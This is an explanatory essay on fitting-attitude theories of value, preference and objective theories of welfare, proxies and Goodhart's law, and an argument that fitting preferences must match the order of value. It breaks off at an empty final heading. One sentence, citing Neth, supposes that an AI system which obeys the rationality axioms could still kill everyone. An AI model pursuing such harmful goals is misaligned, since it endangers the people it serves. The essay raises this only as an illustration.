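# Must Fitting Preferences Match Actual Value? Fitting Attitudes, Proxies and Goodhart's Law

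## Value, preference, fittingness and proxies

In the philosophy of value, fitting-attitude theories explain what is good in terms of what it is fitting to value, and what is better in terms of what it is fitting to prefer. An attitude is fitting when its object merits it, as an admirable person merits admiration. If such a theory is right, it seems that everyone with fitting preferences must rank things the same way, in order of their value. Some philosophers find that very hard to believe, and they disagree about whether a fitting-attitude theorist can avoid it. A related problem arises when people pursue a proxy for what they care about, such as exam marks in place of learning, because what they want may come to differ from what is good.

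Suppose a man wants to be healthy. He has a sense of what that means, though it is hard to put into words: feeling good in his body, managing difficult physical tasks with ease, and losing the clumsiness that comes from too many hours at a laptop. This is hard to use as a guide on a busy day, so he buys a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, and sets a target. In *Value Capture* (Nguyen 2024), this goes well. After a few months the man asks whether the steps have made him happier and his body more able, and he keeps the target, changes it or drops it. Nguyen also describes two friends of a relative who took their Fitbits on a long European holiday. They turned down the opera because it offered too few steps, and cancelled dinners because they had not yet met the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. He calls this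 value capture, in which a simplified version of a person's values comes to dominate that person's reasoning.

There are three different questions here: what is good (health, music, an evening with friends), what it is fitting for the couple to want, and what the device measures. A Fitbit counts only steps, so an hour in a canoe may do a person as much good as an hour's walk but barely raise the count. The step count is a proxy, a simpler measure that someone uses in place of the value they have in mind, and few people would confuse it with health if they stopped to think. It is much less obvious that what is good can also differ from what it is fitting to want, and some theories rule out any difference.

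### Good, better and preferred

The word "good" has several uses. A toaster can be good as a toaster, and a bomb can be good as a bomb. Philosophers call this attributive goodness. A thing can also be good for someone, as sleep is good for the sleeper. Value simpliciter is goodness without either qualification. Someone who thinks it is good that a famine ended is not judging how good the famine was as a famine, and need not mean that its end was good for them.

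Some philosophers deny that anything is just plain good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* recounts how Peter Geach argued that attributive goodness is the only intelligible kind. Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson thought "good for" also made sense, but they agreed with him that nothing is just plain good.

One thing is better than another when it has more value. Unlike betterness, a preference always belongs to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent *A* prefers *X* to *Y*". The two relations seem to share a logic. If *X* is better than *Y*, then *Y* is not better than *X*, and the same goes for preferring. Philosophers also commonly take both to be transitive, so that whoever prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z* prefers *X* to *Z*, though some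 dispute this. Because the structure is the same, we can check whether a person's preferences match the order of value.

A separate question is what makes one thing better than another. According to a preference-satisfaction theory, what is good, or good for someone, depends on what people actually prefer or would ideally prefer. According to an objective theory, some things are good whether or not anyone prefers them. An objective theorist can say that the opera was worth hearing even for a couple who no longer wanted to go. A preference-satisfaction theorist has to ask whether the preferences that count are those the couple had on holiday or those they would have on reflection. Most preference-satisfaction theorists refine the theory in some way, since few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better.

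### Orders, amounts and isomorphism

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an order of preference or of value. The number *u*(*A*) is greater than *u*(*B*) exactly when the person prefers *A* to *B* or, if the function represents value, when *A* is better than *B*. Suppose Ann prefers an evening at the opera to a dinner with friends, and prefers the dinner to walking laps of a car park. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 99 and 0. Such a function is ordinal, which means that only the order of its numbers matters, so any change that preserves the order gives an equally good function. A function of this kind exists only if Ann's preferences are transitive and complete. Her preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, she either prefers one or is indifferent.

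An ordinal function doesn't show how much more Ann likes the opera than the dinner. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to infer the relative sizes of such differences from preferences between gambles. Ann is offered a choice between the dinner for certain and a ticket that gives her the opera with probability *p* and the laps otherwise. We vary *p* until she is indifferent, say at 0.6. The dinner then has the same utility as the ticket. If the opera counts as 1 and the laps as 0, that utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. So the gain from laps to dinner is one and a half times the gain from dinner to opera. A function that represents the relative sizes of these gains is cardinal.

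The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply every number by 50 and add 20, the laps, the dinner and the opera get 20, 50 and 70, and the ticket is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50, still the same as the dinner. In general, we can replace *u* with *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, and still represent the same preferences. This is a positive affine transformation, and a cardinal utility function is unique up to such transformations. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but the larger of two rises in Celsius is also the larger in Fahrenheit. Squaring Ann's original numbers keeps their order (0, 0.36, 1) but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The ticket would still be worth 0.6 and the dinner only 0.36, as if Ann preferred the ticket, when in fact she is indifferent.

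Here, two rankings of the same things are isomorphic when they put those things in the same order. Suppose the three evenings actually have the values in the first column of numbers.

| Evening | Value | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Dinner with friends | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Laps of the car park | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ann's preferences are isomorphic to value. Her numbers are not the same as the numbers for value, but for every pair of evenings she prefers one to the other exactly when it is better. Ben's preferences are not isomorphic to value, because he puts the laps above the dinner. He is right about the other two pairs, but a single reversal is enough. (Mathematicians use the word more loosely. They call two orders isomorphic if some one-to-one pairing of the items preserves the order, and by that test any two strict rankings of three items would pass.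 Philosophers of value pair each item with itself.)

### The fitting-attitude schema

Some evaluative words are plainly tied to an attitude. The admirable is what it is fitting to admire, and the lovable is what it is fitting to love. To call an attitude fitting is to say that its object merits it, regardless of what people do or could feel. A swindler may have thousands of admirers without being admirable, and a lovable child may have nobody who loves her.

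Fitting-attitude theorists extend the pattern from the admirable to the good and the better:

- *X* is good if and only if it is fitting to value *X*.
- *X* is better than *Y* if and only if it is fitting to prefer *X* to *Y*.

The schema alone only correlates value with fitting attitudes, so philosophers with very different views can accept it. The fitting-attitude theory adds an order of explanation by saying that *X* is good *because* it is fitting to value it. An opponent can reverse this and say that valuing *X* is fitting because *X* is good. Many people find the reversed order more natural, and it suits anyone who holds, as G. E. Moore did in 1903, that nothing more basic explains goodness. One argument for the fitting-attitude theory is that it is more economical. It explains the admirable, the lovable, the shameful and so on by one relation between attitudes and their objects, while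 a theorist who starts from the objects needs a separate basic fact for each.

The theory also offers an answer to Geach. Someone who cannot make sense of "just plain good" may still understand the claim that a thing merits being valued, and if the first reduces to the second, it is no longer mysterious. The theory treats other kinds of goodness similarly. According to the encyclopedia, Richard Rowland holds that a thing is good for a person when anyone who has reason to care about that person thereby has reason to value the thing. Rabinowicz (2013), in *Value*, explains how the analysis separates ends from means. What it is fitting to favour for its own sake has final value, and what it is fitting to favour for its effects has instrumental value, which is the only kind a high step count could have.

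Some historians find the idea in Kant, but the usual starting points are Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and Franz Brentano in 1889. Sidgwick wrote of the attitudes one "ought" to have, and Brentano of attitudes that are "correct". A. C. Ewing, in work from 1939 and 1947, made fittingness the fundamental notion and hoped to use it to explain the rest of ethics. Current interest in these theories owes most to T. M. Scanlon's 1998 account, according to which a thing is valuable when it has other properties that give people reasons to respond to it in certain ways. The account is called "buck-passing" because those other properties provide the reasons, and the thing's value adds no further one. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen coined the label "fitting-attitudes analysis" in 2004.

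Scanlon's appeal to reasons faces a well-known difficulty. In Roger Crisp's example, a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. This gives you an excellent reason to value the mud, even though it is worthless. Philosophers call a reason for an attitude "the wrong kind of reason" when it has no bearing on whether the object merits that attitude. So "fitting" cannot just mean "advisable" or "what one ought to feel, all things considered".

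The schema does not specify for whom the attitude is fitting. According to the encyclopedia, that depends on the property. Awesomeness is agent-neutral, because awe at something awesome is fitting for anyone. Shamefulness is agent-relative, because a shameful act calls for shame only from the person who did it and perhaps those close to that person. Philosophers usually take value simpliciter to be agent-neutral. If it is, and if the schema for "better" holds, then fitting preferences have the same order as value, and whatever is fitting for one person to prefer is fitting for everyone to prefer. This is the isomorphism thesis, which *Fitting Attitudes and Value as Richness* presents as a consequence of the standard theory and calls "quite incredible".

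One source of the disbelief is partiality, which is caring more about some people or things because of one's own connection to them. A father who prefers his own daughter's recovery to that of a stranger's daughter seems to be responding as he should, even though her recovery may be no better from an impartial standpoint. *Value and Idiosyncratic Fitting Attitudes* describes the resulting problem for fitting-attitude theories in general, which is that what it is fitting to value may differ from what is valuable in cases of partiality.

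### Goodhart's law

The literature on proxies began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many began to manage the quantity of money instead. Money can be measured in several ways (cash alone, for instance, or cash plus various bank deposits), and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy".

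By 1975 many of the statistical relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the damage seemed worst for the totals that the authorities had picked as targets. At a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney that year, he proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart (2018) recalls this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, but he does explain why it might hold. People who know that an authority is watching a number have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. The authority also has an incentive to report success, so it may adjust its own conduct or overlook manipulation by others.

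The version most people now quote is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording leaves out the statistics and the central bank, so it applies to step counts and examination marks as easily as to money. It doesn't specify how bad the result is. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes people using a metric so much that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which are different outcomes. A walker who is already fit may add another thousand steps and gain nothing. If he keeps adding steps until he wears out his knees, he is less healthy than before. This is proxy failure, in which maximising a proxy eventually lowers the value it stood for.

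Someone whose preferences match value in every comparison can pursue them as hard as she likes without ever choosing a worse option over a better one. If her preferences match value only roughly, they are themselves a kind of proxy for it, and the harder she pursues them, the more it matters where they differ from value.

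## Two ways to say what an agent should want: from preferences or from value

On some theories, a person's preferences alone settle what is valuable, so they can't fall short of value. Welfare economists often assume the simplest theory of this sort when they infer that a person is better off with something from the fact that she prefers it. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, states the theory this way: *A* is better for a person than *B* if and only if she prefers *A* to *B*. As he points out, the "if and only if" doesn't capture the whole theory, because a preference-satisfaction theorist also holds that her preferring *A* makes it better for her. An objective theorist might accept the correlation for some unusually sensible person, but would say that she prefers *A* because it is better.

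### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

Economists often define preference by choice, so that a person prefers *A* to *B* if she would choose *A* when she could have either. (The definition needs a small repair, since someone who is indifferent will still pick one.) By this definition, Broome prefers brushing his teeth thoroughly to brushing them quickly, because he believes it is good for them. But his dentist has hinted that thorough brushing is wearing them away. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers what is worse for him, and the simple theory is false. Broome says that no one really believes the simple theory.

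Getting what we want can fail to benefit us even when we have made no mistake of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an angry adolescent whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head and wants, at that moment, to pull the trigger to get back at her. He would be better off putting the gun down. A theorist can explain this by counting the boy's desires over his whole life, but merely adding up satisfied desires has an odd result. Parfit (1984) showed this in *Reasons and Persons* with an imaginary drug that is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but it causes a very strong desire for another dose every morning. Someone who takes it for thirty years satisfies about eleven thousand strong desires that he would otherwise never have had, and it is hard to see what good this does him.

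One repair is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. But people can also be ignorant about the kinds of life they could lead. An orphan who has grown up in a monastery may turn down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either life, even though he might have been happier as a gardener. Many philosophers therefore look instead to what a person would want if she were well informed.

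In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who let people acquainted with two pleasures decide which was better, and lists Sidgwick, Rawls and Hare among those who have developed or endorsed it. Richard Brandt (1979) described the test as a kind of therapy, in which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. James Griffin (1986) required that an informed desire come from appreciating the nature of its object. This seems more demanding, because someone can know many facts about a string quartet without appreciating it.

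A fully informed person may want different things for himself than someone who knows less. He has no use for a guidebook, for instance, since he already knows everything in it. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, therefore asks what such a person would want his ordinary self to want. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and with no defect in his reasoning about means to ends. He knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and how little he will enjoy drinking clear fluids. He would still want himself to want the clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place, so on Railton's account they are good for Lonnie.

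Railton calls the ordinary person *A* and his idealised self *A*+. *A*+ ranks what is better and worse for *A*, and *A*'s actual wants can match what is best for him more or less closely. Railton compares Lonnie with Tad, another traveller in the same condition, who happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and feels better.

Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the fluids good for him. The same facts explain what Lonnie-Plus would want, but his wanting the fluids isn't what makes them good for Lonnie. This makes the theory less subjective than it first appears. Still, those facts include Lonnie's psychology, and people differ, so Railton doesn't assume that the same things are good for everyone.

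Philosophers disagree about whether a theory like this is still about satisfying preferences. Sobel imagines that he has no desire to try pineapple but would love it if he did. He thinks that eating some could still benefit him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that giving pineapple to someone who has no desire for it satisfies no desire. On this view, anyone who counts the pineapple as a benefit really holds an objective theory, and uses informed desires only to find out what is good.

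David Enoch made a similar point in "Why Idealize?" (2005). If you want to learn the time from your watch, it makes sense to check the battery, because there is a correct time and the watch may be wrong. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, you would have no such reason to check. Likewise, Enoch argued, it makes sense to inform someone's preferences if they help us find out what is good for her, but not if they make things good for her. So a preference theorist can keep to actual preferences and give the wrong answer about Lonnie, or idealise them and abandon the thought that made the theory attractive.

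Sobel replies that the information gives the person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. He compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time and varies the order. The tester can do all this double-blind, without any idea of which flavour ought to win. This is a good defence of adding information, but it doesn't obviously help a theorist who also wants to rid the ideal self of neurosis or cruelty, because it is hard to decide what to remove without first deciding which preferences are bad.

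### Goods that need nobody's preference

Objective theorists avoid Enoch's problem by accepting that there was already a right answer. In 1903 Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. Its value would be intrinsic, belonging to the world itself and not depending on any effect on anyone.

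Moore also denied that "good for me" adds anything to "good". He argued that if pleasure is good for me, then either the pleasure or my having it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves out what is special about welfare. A world containing only a Vermeer painting may be good, but it isn't good for anyone, whereas a life can be good for the person living it.

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described objective list theories, on which certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them. His examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being aware of true beauty, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty. A list theorist can simply say that each good thing benefits people in its own way, whereas a perfectionist such as Thomas Hurka explains them all as ways of developing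 human nature.

Aristotle gave objective theorists one of their main arguments when he wrote that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire". A woman who wants to write a great novel usually wants to because she thinks it would be a fine thing to do, and her reason for thinking so is not that it would satisfy her desire. A preference theorist may answer that her reason for wanting something need not be what makes getting it good for her. That is possible, but it means that she is wrong about why her novel matters.

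Fitting-attitude theories fall between these two families. They explain value by attitudes, as preference theories do, but the attitudes have to meet a standard that isn't set by anyone's psychology. In his account of welfare, for example, Stephen Darwall suggests that for something to benefit a person is for it to be something one ought to want for her sake, in so far as one cares about her. People who care about her may therefore be wrong about what they ought to want for her.

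In the previous section, Ben preferred laps of a car park to dinner with friends. The theories differ about what would make the dinner better.

| Theory | What makes the dinner better | Could Ben be informed and coherent, and still prefer wrongly? |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised preference | Ben would prefer it for himself if he were fully informed and reasoned well | No |
| Fitting attitude | It is fitting to prefer the dinner | Yes |
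| Objective | What the dinner offers, such as friendship | Yes |

The table simplifies, because "better" in the first row means better for Ben, while the other theories can apply to value simpliciter as well.

### What the axioms leave open

Economists and decision theorists usually model an agent without deciding between these theories. They take her preferences as given and require only that they be coherent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces this approach to early twentieth-century doubts about whether numbers for utility meant anything. Vilfredo Pareto and other ordinalists argued that only people's choices could give judgements of utility a secure foundation.

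The main requirements are completeness and transitivity. The best-known argument for transitivity involves a stamp collector who prefers stamp *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she starts with *A* and pays a dealer ten cents to swap it for *C*. She then pays ten cents to swap *C* for *B*, and another ten to swap *B* for *A*. She has *A* again but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the swaps. Critics reply that the argument works only if she will pay for every swap, and that preferences between stamps don't by themselves determine what she will do once money is involved.

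If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, a representation theorem supplies a utility function. For a finite number of options, the proof gives each option a score equal to the number of options, including itself, that she likes no better than it. If she prefers *X* to *Y*, then by transitivity every option that counts towards *Y*'s score also counts towards *X*'s. *X* itself counts towards its own score but not towards *Y*'s, so *X* scores higher. If she is indifferent between two options, they get the same score. By completeness there are no other cases, so the scores represent her preferences. For Ann's three evenings, the scores are 3, 2 and 1.

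Two more axioms apply to preferences over gambles. Independence requires that if she prefers *A* to *B*, she also prefers a ticket for *A* to a ticket for *B* when both give the same chance of winning and the same consolation prize. Continuity requires that if she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, she ranks some gamble between *A* and *C* above *B* and another below it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who satisfies all four axioms ranks gambles by their expected utility, for some cardinal utility function.

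None of this shows that her preferences are good. Ben's preferences are also complete and transitive, so by the theorem he has a utility function too. If we reverse every preference of a coherent agent, the reversed preferences are still complete and transitive, and they still satisfy the axioms for gambles. If *u* represented the original preferences, −*u* represents the reversed ones. So if one coherent agent always prefers the better option, an equally coherent agent could always prefer the worse one.

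In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses this point to argue that obeying the axioms doesn't solve the problem that leads people to use proxies, which is that they often can't write down what they value. Anyone who obeys the axioms gets a utility function "for free", but it could be any utility function. Someone who cares only about step counts can obey them too. Neth also gives the example of an AI system that is known to obey the axioms, which would be no reassurance about safety because the system could still kill everyone. We might ask it to learn our preferences as well, but under the theorem's assumptions this is equivalent to learning our utility function, which was the original difficulty.

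The axioms may require even less than this suggests. Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, argues against what he calls the moderate Humean, who thinks that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to staying at home because staying would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. He then has four options, and his preferences among them contain no cycle. If people may always divide options like this, nobody ever violates transitivity. Broome argues that preventing this requires rules about which differences it is rational to care about, and that these rules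 already restrict what people may prefer.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the moderate Humean by arguing that decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent, and so does not determine which descriptions are legitimate. This defense may succeed, but only by letting the agent's own concerns determine what coherence requires of him.

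In *Weighing Goods* Broome starts from value. He takes economists' formal methods for preferences and applies them to betterness. If "better than" obeys the axioms, as he argues it does, the same theorems provide numbers that represent how good things are. A theory of what to want then needs only the further principle that one should prefer what is better. Broome allows that preferences may sometimes determine a person's good, though he thinks they don't always, and his method applies either way. But the axioms don't show which things are better or which to prefer, and Broome later advised ethics to borrow the form of economics without its substance.

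### Hard cases for preference theories

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in 1983 to describe adaptive preferences, which arise when people stop wanting what they can't have, without ever deciding to. Martha Nussbaum found real examples in India. One was Jayamma, who worked for many years at a brick kiln in Kerala. Women there did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because she knew this was how things were and would be. If what is good for Jayamma depends on her actual preferences, equal pay would have done her little good, and someone could have made her better off by lowering her hopes further.

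Information helps with some of these cases. Like the orphan in the monastery, Jayamma might want more if she knew how women lived elsewhere. Information wouldn't change what the fox wants, since he already knows what grapes are. But Railton's test does more than fill in facts. Lonnie-Plus also knows which new tastes Lonnie could acquire, and an ideal fox would know how much he would enjoy grapes once he had them.

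Adapting also isn't always a mistake. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess may be doing as well as anyone could. Elster objected to how the preference arises, through a process that the person neither chose nor noticed. A preference theorist can adopt this objection and discount preferences with a bad history, but then has to explain what makes a history bad without appealing to what the person lost. The case is hardest if Jayamma's ideal self has also adapted and would want nothing better for her. An idealised-preference theorist then has to accept that nothing better would be good for her. Whether many real people are like this is a question for psychology.

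Rawls described a man who can earn his living by solving hard mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the grass-counter is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows about all the lives open to her and still wants above all to count the grass on Harvard's lawns. She has the facts right and her preferences can be coherent, yet many people find it incredible that this is the best life for her.

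Rawls accepted that his own theory made counting grass the man's good. Railton offers a better defence of that answer. He suggests that when an end seems pointless or repulsive, we can often criticise it in other terms, for instance as cruel or philistine, without adding that it could never be good for anyone. Some people may need unappetising things in order to flourish, and denying this would be wishful thinking. This is persuasive if the person is truly happy counting grass, but less so if she merely wants to count, takes no pleasure in it and misses her friends.

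Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about time, or about whether he will be the one in pain. His preferences can also be coherent. If he ranks prospects by their total pain on days other than Tuesday, and always prefers less, his preferences are complete and transitive. Parfit still thought him irrational, because the mere fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

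Sharon Street has defended the man. She thinks that once we describe such a person in enough detail, it is no longer obvious that he is making a mistake. His preferences might change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her view that his selves at different times are then in effect at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. In that case, a theorist who counts preferences over a whole life can say that the operation is bad for him, because he will desperately want it to stop. Alternatively, his indifference might continue through Tuesday, but then it is not clear that he is in agony at all.

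This is a fair answer to the charge that preference theorists must call the man's agony good for him, but it doesn't settle what he should want on Monday. Anyone who thinks this depends only on his informed preferences at the time has to say he should schedule the operation for Tuesday, while an objective theorist can say he should want to avoid the agony.

### Hard cases for objective theories

Suppose a woman has taken opera classes, learned Italian and gone to the best productions, and opera still bores her. If the appreciation of great music is on the list, an objective theorist seems to imply that her evenings at the opera were good for her. Railton stated the general worry in an often-quoted passage from another 1986 paper. He wrote that what is intrinsically valuable for someone must have some connection with what he would find compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational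 and aware. To suppose otherwise would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, reports that many philosophers agree that this is true of well-being in some sense, but with little consensus on what it requires.

The objection's reach depends on the words "at least if he were rational and aware". If a good must attract the person as he is now, the objection rules out both objective lists and the view that clear fluids are good for Lonnie, who finds them distasteful. If the good need only attract him once he is rational and aware, an objective theorist can often agree, since a person who really understood friendship would probably find something attractive in it. The theorist has to disagree only about someone who understands a good completely and still doesn't care about it, like the woman at the opera.

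Some objective theorists change the theory to account for her. Parfit, Joseph Raz and Susan Wolf have discussed a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. The opera then doesn't benefit the woman, and counting grass doesn't benefit the mathematician, however much she wants to do it. This compromise is attractive, but it implies that if a man with severe depression takes no pleasure in his children and wants nothing from them, their love doesn't benefit him at all.

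Others keep the theory and describe the goods more carefully. Friendship involves caring about one's friend, so nobody can have it and be entirely indifferent. Appreciating music may likewise involve more than sitting through it, in which case the woman hasn't yet had that good. This reply is harder to make about knowledge, since people can know things that bore them. A theorist may also accept the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory could be élitist and still be true, and that its truth wouldn't entitle anyone to force people to go to the opera. Freedom to run one's own life may itself be on the list of goods.

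Railton's worry is about what is good for someone, so it doesn't apply to the claim that something is good simpliciter. Moore's beautiful world would engage nobody, because nobody is in it, but that is no objection to calling it good.

The other common objection is that people disagree about what belongs on the list. Moore valued the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects above everything else, Parfit included developing one's abilities, and a hedonist would list only pleasure. One test, from Aristotle, is that a complete account of the good life must leave nothing out. If adding knowledge to a life that already has friendship and pleasure makes it better, then a list with only friendship and pleasure is incomplete. But to apply the test, we must already judge that the life with knowledge is better, so it won't persuade someone who disagrees.

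Preference theorists face much the same problem, because they have to judge which idealisation is right and test their answers against cases such as the orphan monk and the grass-counter. Hedonists also rely on judgements about cases, so the need for such judgements is no special objection to objective theories. But the disagreement matters more if the theory is to guide preferences, because a list of goods does not rank them. Two people may both count friendship and knowledge as good and still disagree about whether to spend the evening with a friend or a book.

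### When matching comes free

On an idealised-preference theory, one thing is better for a person than another exactly when her ideal self would prefer it for her. This guarantees that her ideal self's preferences for her match what is better for her in every comparison. On Railton's version, the match is equally guaranteed because the same facts about the person explain both what is good for her and what her ideal self prefers for her. Her actual preferences can still be wrong, as Lonnie's were.

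This guarantees a match for one person at a time. Lonnie's ideal self wants him to have clear fluids, and a healthy traveller's ideal self may want the traveller to have milk. The isomorphism thesis doesn't follow, because it concerns value simpliciter and requires everyone to have the same preferences. An example of Broome's shows that we can't get value simpliciter just by looking for preferences that everyone shares, either. A river is about to flood one side of a valley, and nobody knows which. The government could tax the farmers and prevent the flood, leaving them all modestly prosperous. Otherwise half of them will be ruined, and the rest will grow rich for lack of competition.

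Suppose ruin counts as 0, modest prosperity as 8 and riches as 10. Each farmer is optimistic and gives herself a 90 per cent chance of escaping the flood. She expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 without the flood works and 8 with them, so she prefers not to have them. But half the farmers are certain to be ruined, so the average without the works will be 5, and all the farmers prefer the worse outcome. Broome stipulates that they are rational and well informed by ordinary standards, since there is no objectively correct probability that they have got wrong. He is inclined to think that the government should respect their wishes and not build, but he takes this to be a point about democracy that doesn't make the flood a better outcome.

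For a fitting-attitude theorist, fitting preferences match betterness by definition, but a person's psychology doesn't settle which preferences are fitting. On an objective theory, people's preferences may fail to match value however well they reason from their own wants. If mathematics and friendship are better than counting grass, the Harvard mathematician should prefer them instead. She already knows all the facts about these activities and her preferences are coherent, so she would have to change what she cares about.

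## The argument that fitting preferences must match value

A fitting-attitude theorist can tell the Harvard mathematician that she wants the wrong things. If the isomorphism thesis is true, the theorist can say the same to a great many other people, because whenever two people have opposite preferences about the same two things, at least one of them is responding unfittingly. In *Fitting Attitudes and Value as Richness*, Graham Oddie, who rejects the thesis, derives it from assumptions that fitting-attitude theorists usually make, which we can set out as three premises:

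1. *X* is better than *Y* if and only if it is fitting to prefer *X* to *Y*.
2. If a preference is fitting for one person, it is fitting for everyone.
3. Fittingness singles out one ranking. For any two things, no more than one of these is fitting: preferring the first, preferring the second, or being indifferent.

The conclusion is that everyone who responds fittingly ranks things in the same order, which is the order of value.

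Suppose two people have all the preferences that are fitting for them and no others. If the opera is better than the dinner, it is fitting to prefer the opera (premise 1). This preference is fitting for both people (premise 2), and no other attitude to the pair is fitting (premise 3), so both prefer the opera. Conversely, if one of them prefers the opera, her preference is fitting, since she has no other kind, so the opera is better (premise 1). The same reasoning works for any pair, so each person's preferences match value and therefore match the other's.

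The ranking may have gaps. If two things can't be compared, people who respond fittingly have no preference between them, so they still agree. But "fitting" has to mean more than "permissible". If it meant only that, and it were permissible to prefer the opera and also permissible to prefer the dinner, premise 1 would imply that each is better than the other. Someone who wants to allow both preferences therefore has to change premise 1, for instance by saying that the better thing is the one we are required to prefer.

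### Erin and Tammy

Oddie tests the conclusion on two conservationists. Erin has loved egrets since childhood, when she photographed and drew them in the wetlands near her home. She studied evolutionary biology but took a well-paid job at a hedge fund. She learns that the fund has a controlling share in a plan to build houses and a supermarket on the wetlands, which would destroy the egrets' habitat. She otherwise likes her job and finds the decision hard, but she resigns, takes part-time work for much less money, and starts the Wetlands Preservation Project to fight the development.

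Tammy loves the takahe, a rare bird native to New Zealand, but lives ten thousand miles from there. By 1930 people believed the bird was extinct, but one was seen in Fiordland in 1948, and there were roughly two hundred when Oddie wrote. Tammy is not good at fieldwork or campaigning. She decides she can help most by working harder at her lucrative job in real estate and giving the extra money to the Takahe Preservation Foundation.

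Erin also hears about the takahe. The hedge fund would take her back, and she could send her extra earnings to Tammy's foundation, but she would have to abandon the Wetlands to the developers. She has no real desire to do this and carries on as before. Oddie thinks both women are responding fittingly.

He compares the two habitats using a theory on which richer things are more valuable, where being rich means uniting a great deal of complexity. Any other theory that ranked one habitat above the other would raise the same problem. Suppose that saving the takahe would be better, since it might disappear altogether, whereas egrets have plenty of other places to live. By premise 1 it is fitting to prefer saving the takahe, and by premise 2 it is fitting for Erin to prefer it. So it is unfitting for her to put the Wetlands first. Presumably she should want to return to the hedge fund, work longer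 hours for the company that is destroying the place she loves, and send the money to New Zealand.

It is hardly easier for her if the two habitats are equally valuable. She should then be indifferent between them, and might toss a coin to decide which to help. If the takahe's habitat became very slightly richer, she should drop the Wetlands at once and join Tammy.

The argument may not take her quite that far. Premise 1 ranks outcomes, and the outcome in which Erin goes back to the hedge fund includes her own unhappiness as well as the loss of the Wetlands. A defender of the thesis can count both against it. The thesis also allows Erin to prefer doing fieldwork herself while Tammy prefers selling houses herself, because these preferences are about different things and both arrangements may be for the best.

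The two women's preferences clash only if they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Oddie provides such a pair by stipulating that Erin prefers the survival of the Wetlands to the survival of the takahe's habitat. A defender of the thesis must therefore accept that if only one of the two places can survive, Erin should hope it is the takahe's habitat. She may not be to blame for hoping otherwise, since people can't always help what they love, but according to the thesis she is still making a mistake.

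### Matching in order and matching in degree

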